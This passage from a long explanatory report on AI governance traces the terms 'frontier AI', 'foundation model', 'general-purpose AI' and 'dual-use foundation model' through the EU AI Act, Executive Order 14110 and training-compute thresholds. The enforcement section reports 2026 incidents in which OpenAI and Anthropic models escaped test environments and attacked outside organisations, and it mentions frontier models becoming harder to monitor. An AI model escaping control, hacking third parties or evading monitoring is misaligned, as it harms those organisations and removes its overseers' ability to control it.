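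One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

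The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If concern about catastrophe pushes out other concerns, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The results were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *P* value |
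|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

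The *P* value measures how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *P* value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses at once makes a few striking results likely by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, came very close to the usual cut-off for significance. It was probably a fluke, since it did not appear again in the larger third study. However, half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third study's were American, so the researchers did not repeat the test in Britain, where the complaint had been loudest.

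People also started out more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, they thought AI was both more capable of causing bias, misinformation or job losses than a catastrophe and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued from research on public messaging that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, and that hearing about effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raised people's concern more.

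This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about discrimination, but it covers a single sitting with five headlines, not years of news coverage. The headlines were about existential risk, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the term "frontier AI" affects anyone's priorities. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

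A more serious limitation is that survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a legislative committee with time for one hearing must choose its subject, and a ministry with ten AI specialists must decide what they will work on. Attention to one kind of harm is most likely to displace attention to the other where time, money and staff are limited, and the experiments did not study those settings.

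The evidence on resources is thin. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, written for *Science* before the Bletchley summit, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. They also mentioned the £100 million that Britain had given its taskforce. But a company could have cut those teams to save money whether or not it cared about future models, and the taskforce's funding does not show that Britain would otherwise have spent the £100 million on, say, investigating biased hiring software.

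### Separate laws for separate harms

Supporters of frontier laws now reply that legislatures can deal with both problems through separate laws. Maldonado describes two layers of law. Frontier laws deal with disasters, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and apply to companies that build the most capable models. Other laws deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and apply to whoever uses a system, however advanced it is. Her examples of the second layer are Colorado's statute on automated decision-making, Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions.

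California and Illinois also have frontier laws, so two of the three states that have legislated on frontier models have acted on systems in use as well. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that work on one subject prevents work on the other, but the two may still compete for legislators' time. Even California, which has a large legislature with many staff and a long interest in technology, might have done more about hiring software if nobody had been working on SB 53, and a smaller state may have time for only one AI bill.

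Williams and Winters's argument gives this reply some support, although they were criticising the word "AI", not "frontier AI". They wrote that when legislators group well-understood systems with new technologies whose risks are unknown, every bill becomes a vote on technological progress, and companies can defeat a modest rule on hiring software by warning that it will prevent a cure for cancer. By that standard, "frontier model" is a fairly useful term, because a bill about frontier models is clearly not about COMPAS, and a legislator can support a bill on one without taking a position on the other.

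Still, a separate layer of rules is useful only if someone writes and enforces it. The signatories of the letter to Sunak wanted the government to treat harm from existing systems as urgent; they weren't asking for frontier rules to cover loan decisions. Telling them that this harm belongs in a different law does not make the government treat it as urgent.

The objection would be confirmed if work on frontier AI had measurably reduced work on deployed systems. Researchers could count committee hearings, regulators' staff and research grants on each subject before and after 2023, and compare governments that took up frontier AI with similar ones that did not. They could also ask legislators whether they had dropped a bill on automated decisions to make room for one on frontier AI. If spending on both subjects grew, the objection would be weaker, though frontier AI might still be getting more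 than its share.

### The frontier as a metaphor

In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object to the word "frontier" because of its history. They call the American frontier a "permission structure", a story that let people take what they wanted and feel justified. Settlers described the West as open although other people lived there. Sanders and Schneier think AI companies treat data similarly. They compare training on copyrighted work without permission to the way Californian gold miners trespassed on public land, staked private claims there and took the water rights.

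Their second concern is that a frontier seems to promise growth without harm. In the American West, that growth harmed other people. In AI, they argue, the people harmed include the Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing data for OpenAI, including descriptions of murder and sexual abuse. They add that this can't be equated with slavery. Gina Helfrich (2024) went further, calling on people in the subtitle of *The harms of terminology* to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'".

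The word "frontier" also suggests an advance that nobody can stop. Officials at the time of the Bletchley summit tended to talk about AI as a force of history. According to the European University Institute, those behind the summit and similar initiatives stressed that frontier AI was bringing humanity to a historic turning point. People who believe progress is certain may discuss how to manage it but not whether a company should build the next model.

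Companies did much of what Sanders and Schneier describe without relying on the term. Their examples include Uber and Airbnb, which ignored or found ways around local taxi and hotel laws long before chatbots were called "frontier AI". AI developers were also training models on copyrighted text before 2023. The desire for profit explains this behaviour well enough. Sanders and Schneier argue by historical analogy and do not try to separate the term's influence from that of the profit motive.

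The metaphor can also support regulation, because many people think of a frontier as a lawless place that needs a sheriff. Sanders and Schneier themselves call the United States "the Wild West" of AI to criticise its lack of rules, and Axios announced in 2026 that the "Wild West era" of AI development was over because the companies wanted regulation. In law, the word "frontier" now marks the developers who have extra duties, such as the paperwork California requires.

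The suggestion of inevitable progress may come more from the definition than from the metaphor. If frontier models are whichever ones are most capable at the time, there will always be a frontier, and a policy based on that definition will apply to each new set of leading models. "State-of-the-art AI" or "the most advanced AI" would have the same effect without the metaphor. The term also doesn't prevent anyone from proposing a halt. The white paper discussed licences for developing frontier models, and the companies at Seoul promised not to develop one if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

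Lazar, who had questioned the terms of the AI safety debate in *Science*, later defended the study of systems that don't exist yet. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he considered the charges that such work adds to hype, distracts from present harm and assumes that technology follows a fixed course. In response, he proposed limiting speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from existing AI and societies. Someone could follow this advice and still use the word "frontier".

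The word may still have an effect. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* says that metaphors and framings can strongly influence policy agendas, but this is a general claim about language, and none of the critics cites a test of "frontier AI" itself. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving people the same description of a model and the same proposed law, changing only whether the text said "frontier AI", "advanced AI" or "high-risk AI". They could then ask whether the company should be allowed to train on copyrighted books, whether anyone could stop development, and whether the law was a good idea. Legislative staff would be better subjects than the general public because they help write the laws. If those who read "frontier" were consistently more willing to let companies break rules, or more inclined to think that nobody could stop them, Sanders, Schneier and Helfrich would have a strong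 case for choosing another word.

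## Rival legal terms: general-purpose, foundation and dual-use models

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments and companies used "frontier AI" in non-binding promises. Officials in Brussels and Washington, who were writing binding duties during the same period, chose other terms. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". An American executive order of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models". The term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University coined in 2021, influenced both texts.

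### "Foundation model" and its critics

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, including GPT-3 and BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They thought the important change was that developers no longer built a separate model for each job. Almost all the best language software was now adapted from one of a few models, so improving one could help every product built on it, and a bias could spread just as widely. This is a basic argument for regulating models as well as uses, because the developer can correct a shared flaw once, whereas regulators of particular uses would have to find it in each product.

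Stanford's new research centre took several weeks to choose the name "foundation model". Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, describe a tournament of candidate names in which everyone at the centre had a say. The rejected names included "inframodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". The group thought "language model" was too narrow, because models of this kind could also handle images or proteins. It preferred "foundation model" to "general-purpose model" because "foundation" suggested that the model was unfinished and needed adapting. The word also implied that people should build such models carefully.

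Critics thought the name "foundation model" oversold the technology. Jitendra Malik, who studies computer vision at Berkeley, told the centre's workshop that the models were "castles in the air". He explained in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021) that they had no grounding in perception or physical action, though he granted that the castles were useful. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argued that a foundation has to be reliable, as an operating system is for the programs that run on it. When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it ended the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. They also quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called the name a "PR stunt" because it implied that the models were inevitable.

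Meredith Whittaker objected that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name" (Tech Brew, 2021). Researchers had already published a good deal of criticism of large language models, and a new name could distance the models from it. Bommasani and Liang accepted that this history might get lost, but replied that language models were only one kind of foundation model and that the word "foundation" did not imply the models were sound.

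The technical examples have dated, since later models rarely make mistakes like the one about grape juice, and companies did build many products on a few models. Riedl's point about branding has lasted better. The name suited a new research centre that wanted a subject broader than language models, and developers, whose products now sounded like infrastructure. For legislators, the main drawback was that the term sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers models such as BERT, which nobody proposes to test for whether it could help with biological weapons.

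### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the Stanford report. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme.

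In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council of the EU, added "general purpose AI systems" to the draft AI Act, mainly to establish that selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that turned one into a hiring tool would take on the legal duties instead. This suited the large developers, most of them American, and left compliance to their European customers.

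France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for the developers as well. The French definition, which *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces, covered systems intended for "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". A system that only recognised speech would have counted, because many products could use it. Industry groups wanted the Act to exclude general-purpose AI altogether, according to a news report that *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites. The member states kept general-purpose AI in the common position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

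The European Parliament settled its own position on the Act in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). It kept "general purpose AI system" and added "foundation model", with separate duties. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* reports that Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture also favoured "foundation models", arguing that AI researchers used and understood the term better. Under Parliament's text, the developer of any foundation model would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it, whatever its customers did with it. The text made no exception for weak models, so these duties would have applied to far more models than those Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier models a few weeks later.

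### France, Germany and Italy object

By autumn 2023, negotiators were moving towards a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models and lighter ones for the rest. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model and face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself. The Commission had started from the same position in 2021.

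The French and German governments also had companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were Europe's best-known hopes of competing with OpenAI, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against the rules. Critics of frontier rules usually argue that leading companies want them in order to burden their challengers. Here the challengers and their governments lobbied for weaker rules, as one would expect if they believed that argument, but also of any company facing new costs. Supporters of binding rules argued that other European businesses needed them. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect or repair the model, so if the model's developer has no duties, the firm is left responsible for flaws it cannot fix.

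The negotiators reached a deal in December. Developers of all general-purpose models would have legal duties, so the three governments lost on the main point. But the heaviest duties would apply only to a small upper tier, and codes of practice remained a way to comply with the law. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that the wording also changed, from "foundation models" to "general-purpose AI models". The new term kept the Council's adjective, "general-purpose", and Parliament's idea of regulating the model itself.

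### The two tiers

The final Act, as quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition depends on what the model can already do well, whereas the Stanford definition depended on whether people could adapt a model to many tasks.

Every provider of such a model, usually its developer, must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out.

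The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is equivalent to the relative sense of "frontier" and uses the phrase "match or exceed", which 28 countries had accepted at Bletchley a month before the deal.

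The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, passing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel.

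Providers in the upper tier have to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model can enter the tier because of the amount of computation used to train it, with the study of its dangers coming afterwards. The name "systemic risk" is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests that the model has already been found dangerous. Under the Seoul commitments, classification also came before risk assessment.

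Some of the people who shaped the term "frontier AI" now help apply the European one. The 60-member Scientific Panel advises on how to classify models. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, its members include Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who both co-wrote the white paper. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asked in 2023 for evidence that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI".

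### Guidelines and a code of practice

Developers could not tell exactly what "significant generality" and "a wide range" meant, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that compute threshold can still be too narrow to qualify, and one of the Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech. The guidelines therefore exclude the sort of system that France had used to illustrate "general purpose" in 2022.

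Under the guidelines' rough test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Most businesses that fine-tune a large model use far less, so the rules for model providers don't apply to them.

The code of practice, published the same month, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Most leading Western developers signed and Meta refused, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. The code that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023 would have been a substitute for binding duties on models, whereas this one explains how to meet them.

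### Enforcement and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and require changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

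Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for a model's weights and source code when evaluating it, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do. If the risk is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

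The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

By then the AI Office had a harder case to consider. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Office's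 requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission described a further set of questions to the two companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

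Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the law did not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think this puts them outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

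Whether the exemption applies depends largely on the word "before". It seems hard to invoke if the model that escaped was already on sale. The companies have a better case if the model was unreleased, though the Commission can cite its guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main pre-training run. Exempting every unreleased model would leave the upper tier's rules weakest when developers know least about what a new model can do.

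The AI Office also has few staff for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully and verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not focus its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. She has some reason for concern, because the EU has postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, even though the Act began as a law about uses. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2027, sixteen months after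 the rules on models became enforceable.

### "Dual-use foundation model" in Washington

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" begins much like Stanford's, with a model that is "trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

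The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All three resemble dangers in the July white paper, but the order left out a fourth, persuasive disinformation. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, so a chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents would still be a dual-use foundation model if it had the relevant knowledge.

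"Dual-use" comes from export control. Governments use it for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools or certain chemicals, and often require a licence to send them abroad. In that sense the term fits nearly any general technology, so the order's list of dangerous tasks had to narrow the class. Biden had no new statute to rely on, so he based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The term suited that legal basis, because such powers are easier to use on a "dual-use" model than on a "general-purpose" one.

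The reporting duty was much lighter than an export licence. Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The descriptive definition was too vague for companies to know whether they had to report, so the order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department could write its own test. This was ten times the threshold the EU settled on. The order also set a lower threshold for biological models, so a narrow model could count as a "dual-use foundation model" for reporting even if it didn't meet the order's requirement that such models be usable in a wide range of contexts.

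The order required the Commerce Department to keep its test up to date, which was sensible given the history of export rules. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the government had to revise that speed six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up. In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

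### The scientists' choice

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific assessment of AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Although the summit was about "frontier AI", the report covers "general-purpose AI". The broader term allowed it to cover bias, privacy and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control, without first deciding which models counted as frontier. The report could also discuss older and openly available models. The term was a reasonable choice for a panel nominated by some 30 countries, most of which had no frontier developer.

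The report and the EU also both use the term "systemic risk", which can cause confusion because they have used it differently. The report's 2025 edition applied it to broad social effects such as job losses, market concentration and environmental damage. In the AI Act, it means risk that comes specifically from the most capable models. Layoffs caused by a mediocre chatbot could therefore count as a systemic risk under the 2025 report's definition but not under the Act's.

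### What depended on the word

| Term | Source | Test | Duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Stanford, 2021 | Broad training data; adaptable to many tasks | None by itself | Common research term; California's SB 53 builds on it |
| General-purpose AI | International AI Safety Report | Can do a wide variety of tasks | None | Still the report's subject |
| General-purpose AI model | EU AI Act | Significant generality; competent at many tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Enforceable since August 2026 |
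| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | EU AI Act | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Enforceable; Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Dual-use foundation model | Executive Order 14110 | Could seriously threaten security; 10²⁶ operations as an interim test for reporting | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
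| Frontier AI | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Voluntary safety frameworks | Voluntary |
| Frontier model | California's SB 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports; safety frameworks for large developers | In force |

The choice of term makes little difference for the newest flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because they would meet nearly every test in the table. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the American, European and "frontier" terms are attempts to address the same issue but are not synonyms. The distinction is already fading in everyday use. Bertuzzi calls the EU's upper tier "frontier" models, and the groups that wrote to EU leaders asked them to enforce "frontier AI rules".

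The terms differ in how they classify less obvious cases, and there the compute thresholds often matter more than the names. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but well below the American and Californian thresholds. GPT-4 would still be in the EU's upper tier if Brussels had called that tier "frontier models" and kept the same threshold.

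The wording had more influence on what a regulator could ask about. "Systemic risk" includes threats to fundamental rights, so the AI Office can question a developer about discrimination, while the American definition covered weapons, cyberattacks and other threats to security. The AI Office doesn't have to use that power, and its inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn have been mainly about security.

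The different legal origins of these terms also affected when duties begin. The AI Act grew out of European product law, which centres on placing a product on the market, so lawyers can argue over whether its duties cover models that escaped during testing. The American order treated advanced models as a matter of national defence and asked companies to report when they were still planning to train one. Had it remained in force, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have avoided its reporting duty merely because a model was unreleased.

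## Defining the frontier by training compute

The EU, California and, until 2025, the US federal government gave the most capable models different names, but all three identified them by the number of operations used in training. This number is an indirect measure of danger, and it may be becoming a less accurate one. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

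### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler made a detailed case for the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Their main reason was that compute tracks capability. As developers use more compute to train a model, its average error in predicting text, or "loss", falls along a curve called a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, or if they fail when many people rely on them.

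Each of these links is only approximate. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how good society's defences are, so Heim and Koessler conceded that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They preferred it to better proxies because it is practical. A company can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so a law can require the company to protect the model from theft during training. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer bought, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

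Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing its abilities much, but with a given algorithm, cutting training compute makes the model worse.

Finally, a compute threshold spares most small developers, at least for a while. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assumed a fairly optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. But they also cited evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $7 million after seven years.

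### Working out the number

For most language models, a simple rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

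Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind a chatbot that alarmed American investors in early 2025, needs one more step. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula takes the smaller number, because the other parameters do no work on that token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives:

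6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

A developer can check the result against its hardware. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. About 10,000 of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs never sustain full speed.

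Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute because many developers publish neither the number of parameters nor tokens. Epoch AI then has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. A regulator that relies on compute therefore needs the power to see companies' records.

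A definition based on training compute also has to specify which computing counts. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute and outside companies might fine-tune the same model many times. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Excluding everything after pre-training was reasonable in 2024, but it has become harder to defend as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

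### What the number leaves out

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 white paper that suggested 10²⁶ as an example threshold. In a 2024 paper, she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast.

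The two worked examples support her. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. Better algorithms and better data can both produce such gains. Heim and Koessler acknowledged the problem but described it as natural progress rather than evasion, and expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. That distinction matters little to a regulator, because the rules fail to cover the dangerous model either way.

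Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence that the link has already weakened. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said that the models below 10²⁶ FLOPs included some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and thought progress could speed up as AI did more of the research on them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN relayed McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training. Another user replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above 10²⁶ FLOPs.

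The disclosure also matters for enforcement. Pho had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated. He may be right, but he also said that Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's rule on synthetic data partly deals with this, because the compute used to generate the training examples counts towards the total. But the recital does not mention the much larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model. If that counted too, a small company that bought a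 few million answers from a chatbot to train its own model might become a provider of a model with systemic risk.

A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, but the scaling laws that justified compute thresholds describe pre-training. An operation used to practise programming problems may add more or less to a model's abilities than one used to predict web pages, so two models with the same total compute could differ considerably in skills such as finding software flaws.

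No training threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a user could give a model below the threshold enough time to match one above it. However, the paper doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power without substantial further research. Counting this compute would be awkward for a law about models, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. The same model could fall below the threshold when a person asks it about recipes and above it when a company uses it to run thousands of agents. Agent use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

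### How many models cross the lines

Efficient models can fall below a threshold, but a fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will be covered. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of training compute.

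| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected a similar number, about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its projections ranged from about 10 in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one.

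These forecasts are hard to check because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's public list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch AI calls speculative, have numerical estimates above 10²⁶. The totals for 2026 are surely higher, but Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to suspect that the forecasts for 10²⁶ were too high. The forecasts assumed that companies would keep putting their extra computing power into larger training runs, but at least one leading company has often done without larger runs.

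Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the field and covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If the largest run were Grok-3's, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would fall just below it. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, and it fits the relative sense of "frontier". But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one, and companies could apply the rule only if someone published the compute used in the largest run.

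It isn't obvious whether a fixed threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler thought better algorithms were a reason to lower it. But regulators might raise it if they learned that the models above it were mostly harmless, or if cheaper chips let too many small developers cross it.

### Testing the model or measuring the company

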